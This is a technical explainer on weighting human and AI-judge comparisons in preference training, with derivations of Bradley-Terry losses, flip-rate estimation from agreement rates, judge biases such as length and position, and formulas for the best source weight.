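# Weighting human and AI comparisons in preference training: source weights and noise-aware losses

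## Training on human and AI comparisons together

In preference training, a language model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it after the model can predict text and follow instructions, mostly to shape qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness, clarity and tone. At first people supplied the judgements. Many teams now also use an AI judge, a second language model that reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. Some train on both kinds in a single dataset. Human and AI judgements differ in price, quantity and the mistakes they contain, so a team has to decide whether its training loss should treat them alike.

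### One comparison and its loss

A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as better. People usually label a pair by clicking on one of the two responses, shown side by side. Some interfaces offer a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the grades to A or B before training.

A reward model learns from these labels to give every response a score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, a language model with a small added final layer that outputs a single number. The labels are only relative, so the model can still learn from a good label when both responses are wrong, as the book's chapter *Preference Data* points out.

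Call the two responses A and B, and let the margin h be the score of A minus the score of B. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns the margin into a probability that A wins:

P(A preferred) = σ(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h))

Write z = +1 when the label favours A and z = −1 when it favours B. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the observed label, and its derivative with respect to the margin is short:

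ℓ(h, z) = −log σ(zh) = log(1 + e^(−zh))

∂ℓ/∂h = −z · (1 − σ(zh))

The factor in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the opposite label. The gradient for the model's parameters is the derivative times the gradient of h, which is the gradient of A's score minus the gradient of B's. A pair therefore changes the parameters very little if the model already assigns a high probability to its label.

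Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The margin is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 0.690. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.371 and its derivative with respect to the margin is −0.310, so a training step raises the margin a little. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.171 and the derivative is +0.690, so the step lowers the margin, with a derivative 2.2 times as large in magnitude. Label errors are harmful because, when the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label produces a larger derivative than a right one would.

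Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself and skips the reward model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, give the short derivation. Suppose a developer wants the language model π that earns the highest reward r, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a frozen starting model π_ref. The best such π gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and this term cancels in the difference between two responses. The margin becomes

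h = β · [ log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) ]

With β = 0.1, if a model has raised the log-probability of A by 5 and lowered that of B by 3 relative to the starting model, its margin is 0.8. The loss and derivative are the same as those just computed. A weight or noise correction that operates on h and z in reward models can be used unchanged in DPO.

### Why teams mix the two sources

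The main reason to train on human and AI comparisons together is cost. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a label from an AI model at less than one cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per human comparison, based on crowdworker costs published in 2022. Their AI comparisons on helpfulness prompts cost $0.0102 each, including both writing and judging the responses. A human comparison therefore costs about 130 times as much as an AI one, so a team that spends 90% of its budget on human comparisons and the rest on AI comparisons still gets about 14 AI comparisons for every human one.

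Human labels also take time and organisation. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, and warns buyers that they will probably discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. AI labelling runs at a much larger scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs for their Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models and trained on 26 million. The stage that involved human annotators produced about 1 million pairs, and AI judges labelled some of those too.

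Lambert's rule of thumb, that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data, suggests why developers still pay for human comparisons despite the difference in price. In a mixture, the AI judge might supply most of the comparisons while the human labels keep training close to what people want. Nobody outside the leading developers knows what mix they use.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) built a mixture of human and AI comparisons in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, and its sizes make it a convenient running example. They started with 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, judge the same pairs, and it matched the human label on 68.12% of them. Some of the mismatches are human errors, so 31.88% is not the judge's flip rate. For the mixture,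 they drew 45,000 pairs with their human labels and 110,000 different pairs with Gemini's labels.

Google charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens for this judge, where a token is a word or part of one. If each judgement takes 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which is a guess, the 110,000 AI labels cost about $440. Commissioning 45,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each would cost $58,500.

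### The two-source loss

Let H be the set of human comparisons and A the set of AI comparisons, with n_H and n_A members. A loss that can treat the two differently has the form

L = w_H · Σ_(i in H) ℓ_H(h_i, z_i) + w_A · Σ_(i in A) ℓ_A(h_i, z_i)

In the combined loss, the source weights w_H and w_A set how much each comparison counts, and the loss functions ℓ_H and ℓ_A set how a label acts on the margin. A developer who distrusts one source can give it a loss function that allows for errors in its labels. Simple pooling is the special case where w_H = w_A and both sources use the Bradley-Terry loss. Driss and colleagues use a more general form in which each comparison has its own weight. Their unweighted baseline sets every weight to one, which is simple pooling.

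Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum of L lies, so w_A can stay at 1. But the weight alone does not determine how much influence a source has, because the number of comparisons matters just as much. The source share combines them:

human share = w_H · n_H / (w_H · n_H + w_A · n_A)

In the running example, pooling gives the human source 45,000 / 155,000 = 29% of the loss and the AI source 71%. A human weight of 110/45 = 2.44 makes the shares equal. For a team with 1,000 human comparisons and 110,000 AI ones, the same weight would leave the human share at only 2%. Readers therefore need the dataset sizes to interpret a source weight.

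Giving every comparison equal weight isn't really neutral. When human and AI comparisons are pooled this way, each source's share of the loss depends on how many of its labels the team could afford, so label prices in effect determine the shares. The low price of AI labels is not a good reason to give the AI source 71% of the loss, though there may be good ones.

### Random flips and systematic bias

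Whether pooling does harm depends on the kind of errors in the labels. A random flip is an error unrelated to the content of the responses, such as when an annotator prefers A but clicks on B by mistake. The flip rate ε is the probability of such an error, and in the simplest models it is the same for every pair. AI judges also make roughly this kind of error. Banerjee and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts per pair from their judge, in shuffled order, and on helpfulness pairs about 8% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority for their pair. Taking the majority vote removes much of that noise.

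A majority vote doesn't remove systematic bias, which depends on what the responses contain. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with equal content, one of them padded with elaboration that added no information. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, preferred the padded answer in 100% of the pairs, so asking it again would have produced the same error.

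This is a clear illustration, but a poor guide to the average judge. Xu and colleagues found the bias strong in cheap judges and absent in the most capable ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which has expert human labels, and measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The two studies probably measure different things. Xu and colleagues also found that obvious filler counts against an answer while apparent substance counts in its favour, and a correlation with raw length combines the two effects. A low length correlation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is free of this bias.

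Position bias, a judge's preference for whichever response comes first (or second), can act as random noise or as systematic bias. Norman and colleagues measured it as the distance of the first response's win rate from one half, and it ranged from 0.002 to 0.192. If the team shuffles the order for each pair, position bias affects both responses equally and acts much like random label flipping. If one model's answers always come first, it becomes a systematic bias towards that model. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a position bias above 0.10 even though their verdicts were highly repeatable, so repeatability is weak evidence of correctness.

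Xia and colleagues use "bias" for any gap between the AI judge's preference probability and the human one, including gaps caused by random flips. For choosing a loss, it is more useful to limit the term to errors that depend on content, because pooling human and AI comparisons can work despite random flips but may not work with these errors.

### What pooling does with unlimited data

Take random flips first, and assume that both sources label the same kinds of pairs. Let p be the probability that an error-free label favours A. It need not be 0 or 1, since people differ. A source with flip rate ε favours A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). In the pooled data the relevant rate is the average ε̄ of the two flip rates, with the source shares as weights, and the probability q that a pooled label favours A satisfies

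q = ε̄ + (1 − 2ε̄) · p

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε̄) · (p − ½)

The expected derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss at margin h is σ(h) − q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training stops where this is zero, at h = log(q / (1 − q)). If ε̄ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε̄ is positive, so q is on the same side of one half as p but closer to it, and the fitted margin keeps its sign but shrinks toward zero.

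For instance, suppose the flip rate is 10% for human comparisons and 20% for AI comparisons. If 29% of the comparisons are human and 71% are AI, the average flip rate is 17.1%. A pair with p = 0.80 has a true margin of 1.39, but pooling gives q = 0.697 and a margin of 0.84. Even a pair on which everybody agrees, with p = 1, gets a margin of only 1.58. The better response still scores higher in every pair, but in DPO the margin measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so smaller margins mean the model moves less.

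The guarantee has limits:

- If the sources label different kinds of pairs, the average no longer protects every pair. An AI source with a flip rate above one half would reverse the ordering wherever it is the only source.
- With three or more responses per prompt, the shrunken margins no longer add up exactly to differences between scores. The ordering is still safe if the comparisons cover all pairs of responses evenly.
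- Real datasets are finite, and a noisy label carries less information than a clean one. Pooling can be right in the limit and still waste good labels.

The first step of the argument fails when bias is systematic, because the error rate then varies with the content and can exceed one half on some pairs even when the judge is mostly right overall. Suppose answer A is short and correct, answer B is long and slightly worse, and people favour A with probability 0.7. An AI judge biased towards elaborate answers favours A with probability 0.2. Pooling gives q = 0.29 × 0.7 + 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.345 and a fitted margin of −0.64, so the model learns to prefer the worse answer.

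Equal shares do not correct this pair, because q is then only 0.45. The human share must exceed 60%, which requires a human weight above 3.67 in the running example. A stronger bias would require a larger weight, and raising the weight to correct these pairs also reduces the influence of useful AI labels on all the others.

More data from the same mixture does not help either. Xu and colleagues prove, for a linear model related to Bradley-Terry, that a fit to a biased judge converges to quality plus bias. When the quality gap between two responses is smaller than the opposing bias gap, the fit puts them in the wrong order, however many comparisons it uses. Driss and colleagues' pooled mixture did no better in training than its 45,000 human comparisons alone, though this is limited evidence.

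### The choices in order

A practitioner with two sources of labels meets the decisions roughly in this sequence.

1. How many human comparisons to keep out of training. This comes first because a comparison that has gone into training can no longer give a fair test, and several of the later steps need trusted labels.
2. How reliable each source is, and whether its errors look random or follow the content. This takes some pairs with labels from both sources, and preferably some with labels from several people.
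3. What source weight to give the human comparisons. It is the cheapest change to make, a single number in the loss.
4. Whether to keep the Bradley-Terry loss for both sources or to build a separate flip rate into each. This suits errors that are close to random.
5. What to do about errors that follow the content. The team can use human labels to correct the AI ones, or learn weights that lower the loss on a human-labelled validation set. Learning the weights needs considerably more computation than fixing them by hand.
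6. Whether the result beats simple pooling on human comparisons that played no part in any of the earlier choices.

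## Measuring how reliable each source is

A team can estimate each source's flip rate from how often two labels for the same pair agree, since it has no correct answers to check the labels against. If errors are independent, the rate at which people agree with the AI judge and the rate at which they agree with each other are enough to calculate both flip rates. The team can use the same sample to check whether the judge's errors depend on the content of the responses.

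### Collecting the labels

The team draws a few hundred pairs at random from the pool that supplies its training data, because hand-picked difficult pairs would make both sources look less reliable than they are. Driss and colleagues removed ties and multi-turn conversations before they compared Gemini 3 Flash with Arena users, so their agreement figure applies to the pairs they trained on but not to pairs that users called a tie.

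Each pair needs one label from a person and one from the AI judge, which should use the same prompt and settings as in the main labelling run. A second AI verdict, with the responses in swapped order, will be useful later. For part of the sample, a second person should label each pair without seeing the first label. At the prices given earlier, two human labels for each of 500 pairs cost about $1,300, and two AI verdicts for each cost about $4.

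If the training set contains single votes, the sample used to measure reliability should too. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge comparing the persuasiveness of arguments matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 56.0%. A majority vote is usually wrong less often than a single vote, so these two figures should not be used in the same formula.

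### From agreement to flip rates

Let t be +1 if A is the better response and −1 if B is. A human label is z_H = t · s_H, where s_H is −1 with probability ε_human, which flips the label, and +1 otherwise. The average of s_H is therefore (1 − ε_human) − ε_human = 1 − 2ε_human. The AI label is z_A = t · s_A, where s_A has its own flip probability.

Multiply the two labels. Since t² = 1, the product is s_H · s_A, which is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they differ. If they agree on a fraction a of the pairs, the average product is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. For independent flips, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

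2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε_human)(1 − 2ε_AI)

This is one equation with two unknowns. The second human label supplies another. If two people agree on a fraction b of the pairs, the same argument gives

2b − 1 = (1 − 2ε_human)²

ε_human = (1 − √(2b − 1)) / 2

Annotators need not be equally careful. If the team assigns them to pairs at random, the result is their average flip rate.

In the running example a = 0.6812, so 2a − 1 = 0.3624. If the Arena labels were perfect, ε_AI would be (1 − 0.3624)/2 = 0.319. If instead two users would agree 74.5% of the time, then 2b − 1 = 0.49, its square root is 0.7, and ε_human = 0.15. Dividing 0.3624 by 0.7 gives 0.518, so ε_AI = 0.241. In that case, about a quarter of the errors attributed to Gemini under the assumption of perfect labels come from the users.

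The result depends heavily on b, as the table shows for a fixed at 68.12%.

| Agreement between two people | ε_human | ε_AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.319 |
| 90% | 0.053 | 0.297 |
| 80% | 0.113 | 0.266 |
| 74.5% | 0.150 | 0.241 |
| 65% | 0.226 | 0.169 |

The less people agree with each other, the more reliable the judge appears, and at 56.6% agreement the formula would rate it as perfect. A team that takes b from another dataset can therefore get almost any estimate, depending on which dataset it chooses.

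Sampling error is the smaller problem, but it is not negligible. The standard error of an agreement rate is √(a(1 − a)/n), which is 0.021 for 500 pairs, so the 95% interval for a runs from about 64% to 72%. If ε_human is fixed at 0.15, the corresponding range for ε_AI is 0.18 to 0.30. If all 500 pairs also have a second human label, the interval for ε_human is 0.12 to 0.18, and including this uncertainty hardly widens the range for ε_AI. Halving the width of the intervals takes four times as many pairs.

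### When errors are not independent

The derivation fails if both sources tend to err on the same pairs, and they probably do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with a held-out human coder on text-annotation tasks and found that agreement dropped sharply on texts that people also disagreed about.

Suppose both sources are perfect on half of the pairs and wrong 40% of the time on the other half. Each source's true flip rate is 0.20, but any two labels agree on 76% of the pairs, so the formula gives 0.14 for both sources. Estimating the rates separately for clear and close pairs reduces this error. A bias that people and the judge share also raises their agreement and makes both look more accurate than they are, and splitting the pairs by difficulty does not correct for it.

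The problem is worst when both labels come from AI judges. In *TaP* (2025), AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90% of 300 pairs, well above the agreement among people. With 90% agreement, the two-label formula gives a flip rate of 0.05, which is far too low if the models make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) traced the failure of its AI juries to this dependence between votes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight judges recovered human labels less well than a single small judge trained on human preferences. The second label in the formula for b therefore has to come from a person.

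### Disagreement that is not error

So far, a flip has meant any departure from the better answer, which assumes that every pair has one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, people's preferences can differ. If 85% of people prefer A, two people who make no mistakes agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The worked example used this same agreement rate to estimate a human flip rate of 0.15, but it is also compatible with a flip rate of zero.

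To allow for this, let p again be the probability that an error-free label favours A, and let m be the average of (2p − 1)² over the pairs. If the judge's verdicts, errors aside, split the way people's do, both equations gain the factor m:

2b − 1 = m(1 − 2ε_human)²

2a − 1 = m(1 − 2ε_human)(1 − 2ε_AI)

Nobody knows m, but it cancels when one equation is divided by the other, which leaves (1 − 2ε_AI)/(1 − 2ε_human) = 0.3624/0.49 = 0.74. The data fix this ratio and only bound the rates themselves: ε_human lies between 0 and 0.15, and ε_AI between 0.130 and 0.241. Losses that use a flip rate on top of the Bradley-Terry model should treat 0.15 and 0.241 as upper limits. (A judge that always aimed for the more popular answer would stay near 0.241, so the lower limit depends on how the judge behaves.)

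Collecting more labels per pair only partly separates differences in taste from carelessness. Ten people per pair will show which pairs are close, but an 85:15 split could come from either cause. Asking the same person again some weeks later helps more, because people tend to repeat a settled preference but not an accidental click.

A tie option also helps. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that we cannot tell from forced choices between A and B how many people see no difference. A 60:40 split could mean that 60% of people prefer A, or that 20% prefer A and the other 80% are indifferent and choose at random.

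In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call an item indeterminate when more than one answer is reasonable. They recommend asking raters to mark every answer they could defend. In their test, five commercial models rated comments for toxicity, and the judge that ranked best on the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen by accounting for indeterminacy. The same mechanism applies to preference pairs, but the size of the effect may differ because the models in this test rated single texts.

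In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and 21 language models compared two responses, A and B. Everyone who saw a difference found A warmer and more persuasive, and B more direct. The models favoured A by 15 to 6, while the people favoured B by 4 to 3. The two groups seem to have weighed the same qualities differently. The human majority is fragile with only seven people, but treating the models' verdict as a random flip would ignore this apparent difference in weighting.

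### Looking for patterns in the errors

If the errors are random flips, the features of the responses should not predict which one the judge prefers when it disagrees with people. Length is a simple feature to test first. In a sample of 500 pairs, Gemini and the users would disagree on about 160. Under random flips, the judge should pick the longer response in roughly half of those (47% with the flip rates above, if the longer response is better in 60% of all pairs). If it picked the longer one in 100 of the 160 (62.5%, with a standard error of 4 points), random flips would be a poor explanation. The test shows that the two sources treat length differently, but not which of them is wrong.

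**Length.** A regression can separate the effect of length from that of related features. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) fitted one logistic regression to human choices and another to each AI judge's choices on the same 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The regressions controlled for citations, unique content and the models that wrote the answers. Among people, one standard deviation of extra length lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, it raised the chance by 9.4 to 11.1 points. A fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, which was built for preference judgements, showed no effect.

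Noise in the human labels can't explain the gap, because a flip rate of 0.15 would shrink an effect of 10 points to 7, not to −1. A prompt telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of their verdicts.

The direction reversed on a second dataset, where, across 169 pairs, extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with people and by only 5.9 to 11.2 points with the same three judges. A judge's preference for long answers is a bias only to the extent that people don't share it, and a team has to measure that on its own kind of data.

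The same holds for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 30 pairs to test for a preference for markdown, such as headings and bullet points. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, and the fifth, GPT-4o, roughly matched the people. With only 60 human verdicts, the 57% figure is uncertain by about 13 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

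**Response order.** Swapping the order of two responses tests a judge for position bias without human labels. If a judge flips at random with rate ε, its two verdicts on a pair differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is never above one half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that four open models from 2024 reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the responses changed places, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%. Random flipping can't produce rates above one half, so those judges were following position.

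Newer judges do much better. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) measured how often swapping the order changed a judge's verdict, then corrected for chance by subtracting how often the verdict changed when the same prompt was sent twice. After this correction, swapping the order changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five judges from 2026, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024.

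Verdicts that reverse when the two responses swap places are almost uninformative. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same after the swap and on 47–51% of the pairs where it reversed, which is about chance. A team can drop the pairs with reversed verdicts or average the judge's probabilities over both orders.

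The measurement should also use the verdict from the judge's full answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge did not open with a verdict. The reversal rate was 89.7% when the verdict was read from the first token anyway, and 47.5% when it was read from the full answer.

The team computes the agreement rate separately for each topic, such as coding, writing or medicine. This needs a large sample, because 500 pairs spread evenly over ten topics leave only 50 per topic, which makes each topic's rate uncertain by 13 points either way.

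Human labels can be the less reliable source on specialist topics. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a coding expert prefers a terse, correct program and two generalists prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. When their judgments are pooled, the correct program wins only 31% of the time. On such topics, the second human label should come from someone qualified.

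**The model that wrote the response.** A judge may favour responses from its own model family. To measure this, Awuni and colleagues had four families judge each other's responses in every combination, 9,312 judgements in all. Holding the responses fixed, they calculated how much more support each family got from its own judge than from the other three. The advantage was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, and between 3.4 and 8.4 across all four families. When they instead checked whether each judge preferred its own family's responses to other models', Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, but that check mixes favouritism with quality, because a family may write better responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also holds the response fixed, comparing the ranks that different judges give to the same medical answer.

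When people and an AI judge have labelled the same pairs, the team can easily check whether the judge favours particular writing models. For each model, the team subtracts its win rate among people from its win rate with the judge. Random label flips pull every win rate towards one half, so a positive difference suggests bias only if it is larger than those flips would explain.

All of these splits are observational, and features of responses tend to occur together. Editing a response and checking whether the verdict changes is a cleaner test. Lukassen and colleagues did this with nine kinds of cue. All five judges from 2026 marked down a better answer when it was padded, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. An emotional tone swayed the new judges about as much as the old ones, although the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear.

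The study also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text and cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges. That price would suit bulk labelling, but the accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone.

### Calibrating a judge with few human labels

Calibration turns a judge's verdict into a probability that people would agree with it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives a procedure that suits small samples. If a judge got c of n trusted labels right, its accuracy is modeled as a Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1) distribution. This distribution is wide when n is small, which keeps the judge's influence low until there is evidence. A logistic regression, which can include features such as topic, then adjusts the resulting probability to account for bias that a single accuracy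 figure misses.

Li tested this on panels of judges and found that weak judges were worth keeping. On one benchmark, using all 174 judges gave about half the prediction loss of using only the five most accurate (0.006 against 0.013). A judge that is consistently wrong about something is still informative once the calibration has learned to discount or reverse its verdicts.

Li's benchmarks come with trusted answers. If the team uses single human votes instead, c/n measures how often a source agrees with those votes, and treating it as accuracy would give Gemini 0.68 instead of the 0.76 in the worked example. The team therefore has to correct c/n for human error before using it as an estimate of accuracy.

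Calibration should also stay simple when there are few labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that plain reliability estimates often captured most of the useful signal on current benchmarks, and that tables of how judges' verdicts combine were worthwhile only when there were enough labels to fill them. *DIAL* (2026) reduces the need for human labels by removing position effects from the judges' scores, then using a limited number of human comparisons to learn how those scores relate to human preference.

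Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use no human labels. They fit a Bradley-Terry model to several judges at once, with a parameter for how sharply each judge's probabilities respond to differences in quality. Judges with higher estimates tend to contradict themselves less often by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a reasonable way to spot a noisy judge, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

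A correction learned on one model's responses may also be wrong for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates may differ between the models it evaluates. The human-labelled sample should therefore include responses from every model that contributes to the training pairs, and the team needs a new sample when it adds a model or changes the judge.

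## Choosing a fixed weight for human comparisons

The simplest way to favour human comparisons is to multiply their loss by a constant w and leave the AI comparisons at weight 1. If the only errors in both sources are random label flips, a team can calculate the best w from the agreement rates it has already measured. If the AI judge has a systematic bias, w should be larger, and the team usually has to find it by trying several values.

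### The best weight under random flips

When a pair is near a tie, its true margin h* is small. The logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, σ(h) ≈ ½ + h/4, so an error-free label z has an average of about h*/2. Random flips weaken this signal by multiplying the average by c = 1 − 2ε, but the variance stays close to 1 because both labels are about equally likely with or without flips.

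Near zero, the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is approximately h/4 − z/2. Training stops where the weighted sum of these derivatives is zero, which makes the fitted margin twice a weighted average of the labels:

fitted margin = 2 · (w · sum of human labels + sum of AI labels) / (w · n_H + n_A)

To see how reliable this fit is, square its expected value and divide by its variance. Leaving out the factor h*²/4, which is the same for every w, the result is

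N = (w · n_H · c_H + n_A · c_A)² / (w² · n_H + n_A)

For a dataset of error-free labels, N is simply the number of labels, so for a mixture it is the number of error-free labels that would order the pairs equally well. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight and the best N:

w = c_H / c_A = (1 − 2ε_human) / (1 − 2ε_AI)

N = n_H · (1 − 2ε_human)² + n_A · (1 − 2ε_AI)²

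Each label adds (1 − 2ε)² to the total, but its weight should only be proportional to 1 − 2ε, because noise shrinks a source's average label by that factor, which we can call c. If we divided every label by its source's c, both sources would have the same average, and a rescaled label would have variance 1/c². Inverse-variance weighting would then give it a weight of c². But the loss uses the raw label, which is already c times the rescaled one, so the weight only needs to supply the other factor of c. Weighting by (1 − 2ε)² would discount the noisy source by an extra factor of c.

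### What the weight is worth

In the running example, the value of a weight depends on which pair of flip rates produced the 68.12% agreement. The table shows how many thousands of error-free labels the 45,000 human and 110,000 AI comparisons are worth in two of the cases worked out earlier.

| | Perfect human labels | Noisy human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates (human, AI) | 0 and 0.319 | 0.15 and 0.241 |
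| Human comparisons only | 45 | 22.1 |
| AI comparisons only | 14.4 | 29.5 |
| Simple pooling | 46.5 | 50.5 |
| Best weighting | 59.4 | 51.5 |
| Best human weight | 2.76 | 1.35 |

The gain from upweighting human labels depends heavily on how noisy they are. If they are perfect, pooling loses nearly all the benefit of the judge's labels. The 110,000 extra labels raise the value only from 45 to 46.5, and if the judge's flip rate were above 0.325, pooling would be worse than discarding the AI labels. The best weight improves on pooling by 28%. If the human labels are noisy, the improvement is 2%, which is too small for an ordinary experiment to detect.

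Overweighting human comparisons can also do harm. A team that assumed its human labels were perfect would choose a weight of 2.76. If the labels' flip rate were actually 0.15, the mixture would be worth 45.7, less than with pooling.

Fortunately the best weight does not require separate flip rates, only the ratio c_H/c_A, which the agreement rates fix even when some of the disagreement is a difference in taste:

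w = (2 × agreement between two people − 1) / (2 × agreement of judge and person − 1)

When two people agree on 74.5% of pairs, the weight is 0.49/0.3624 = 1.35. It rises to 1.66 at 80% agreement and falls to 0.83 at 65%, which is below 1 because a single human vote is then less reliable than the judge. When each agreement rate is estimated from 500 pairs, the 95% interval around 1.35 is roughly 1.0 to 1.8.

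Random flips probably don't fully explain this dataset. With noisy human labels, the AI comparisons alone should beat the human ones, 29.5 to 22.1, but Driss and colleagues found the reverse. Either the human labels are better than a flip rate of 0.15 suggests or the judge has a systematic bias.

The calculation also overstates the noisy source's value on clear pairs. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that training on flipped labels amounts to training on clean labels with a hidden weight on each, equal to the probability that the noisy source gives the label divided by the probability that a clean source does. This weight is 1 at an exact tie. If 95% of people prefer A and the judge flips 24.1% of labels, it is 0.77 for labels that favour A and 5.3 for labels that favour B. A source weight multiplies both by the same number, so it can reduce the judge's influence but cannot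 undo this distortion. The margins still shrink, though less than with pooling.

### Adding systematic bias

Now suppose the judge's preferences differ from people's by a fixed amount. Let b be the typical error this causes in a margin (b stood for an agreement rate in the last section). Let v be the variance that one label contributes, so that an estimate from n labels has variance v/n, and assume for now that v is the same for both sources. If the AI source has share α of the loss, the expected squared error of the fitted margin is

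α² · b² + α² · v/n_AI + (1 − α)² · v/n_human

More AI labels reduce the middle term but leave b² untouched. The error is smallest at

best AI share = (v/n_human) / (v/n_human + v/n_AI + b²)

When b is zero this equals n_AI/(n_human + n_AI), the share that pooling gives. Any bias lowers it.

The size of v depends on how much the reward model has to learn. For error-free labels near a tie, v is about 4 times the number of parameters in a linear reward model. With 1,000 parameters, for example, v = 4,000, and the best AI shares with 110,000 AI comparisons are as follows.

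| Human comparisons | b = 0 (pooling) | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 84% | 58% |
| 45,000 | 71% | 54% | 24% |
| 200,000 | 35% | 21% | 7% |

When there are few human comparisons, AI comparisons should make up most of the loss even if the AI judge is clearly biased, because the error from a small human sample is larger than the bias. As human data accumulate, the best AI share of the loss falls, and it falls faster than the share AI comparisons would have if the two sources were simply pooled.

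The same result looks different as a weight per comparison:

w = 1 + n_AI · b² / v

The best weight w does not depend on the number of human comparisons. It rises with the number of AI comparisons, because bias matters more once the AI sample is large enough for its random errors to average out. In the example, the best weight is 2.1 for b = 0.2 and 7.9 for b = 0.5. A team that doubles its AI data without changing w increases the biased source's share, even though the best w is now higher. With unlimited AI labels and b = 0.5, the best AI share would still be only 26%.

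Flips and bias combine in a similar way. If the sources also have flip rates, the best weight becomes

w = (c_H / c_A) · (1 + n_AI · c_A² · b² / v)

where n_AI · c_A² is the number of error-free labels that the AI source is worth. With flip rates of 0.15 and 0.241, a bias of 0.2 raises the weight from 1.35 to 1.75, and a bias of 0.5 raises it to 3.8.

Pooling is worse than using only the human comparisons when b² exceeds v/n_human + v/n_AI, which here means a bias b above 0.35. At b = 0.5, the squared error is 0.089 for the human comparisons alone, 0.152 for pooling, and 0.068 for the best weighting.

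### Theory and tests from other fields

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers studied this trade-off before anyone trained on AI preferences. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves upper bounds on the error of a model trained on a weighted sum of losses from two sources. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, 2024) consider those bounds too loose to show how much weighting helps. They derive the error itself in several simple models, and their expression for estimating an average from two sources is the one minimised above.

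They find, surprisingly, that with the best weight, adding the second source always lowers the expected error in this model, however different that source is. They trace this to Stein's paradox, a result from classical statistics. When estimating three or more averages at once, pulling the estimates towards an arbitrary point by the right amount reduces their total error. So a biased judge can still be useful for reducing overfitting. But the weight has to be nearly right, and with equal weights the error can rise as the second source grows.

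Jain and colleagues tested this on real-world datasets. One experiment trained classifiers to recognise positive film reviews, with IMDB reviews as the real data and reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, another film site, as the substitute. Other experiments combined two image collections that shared no images or categories, or the records of female and male cancer patients. Training on a weighted mix of both sources generally worked better than training on either alone. In the film-review experiment, adding substitute data without weighting could make the results worse.

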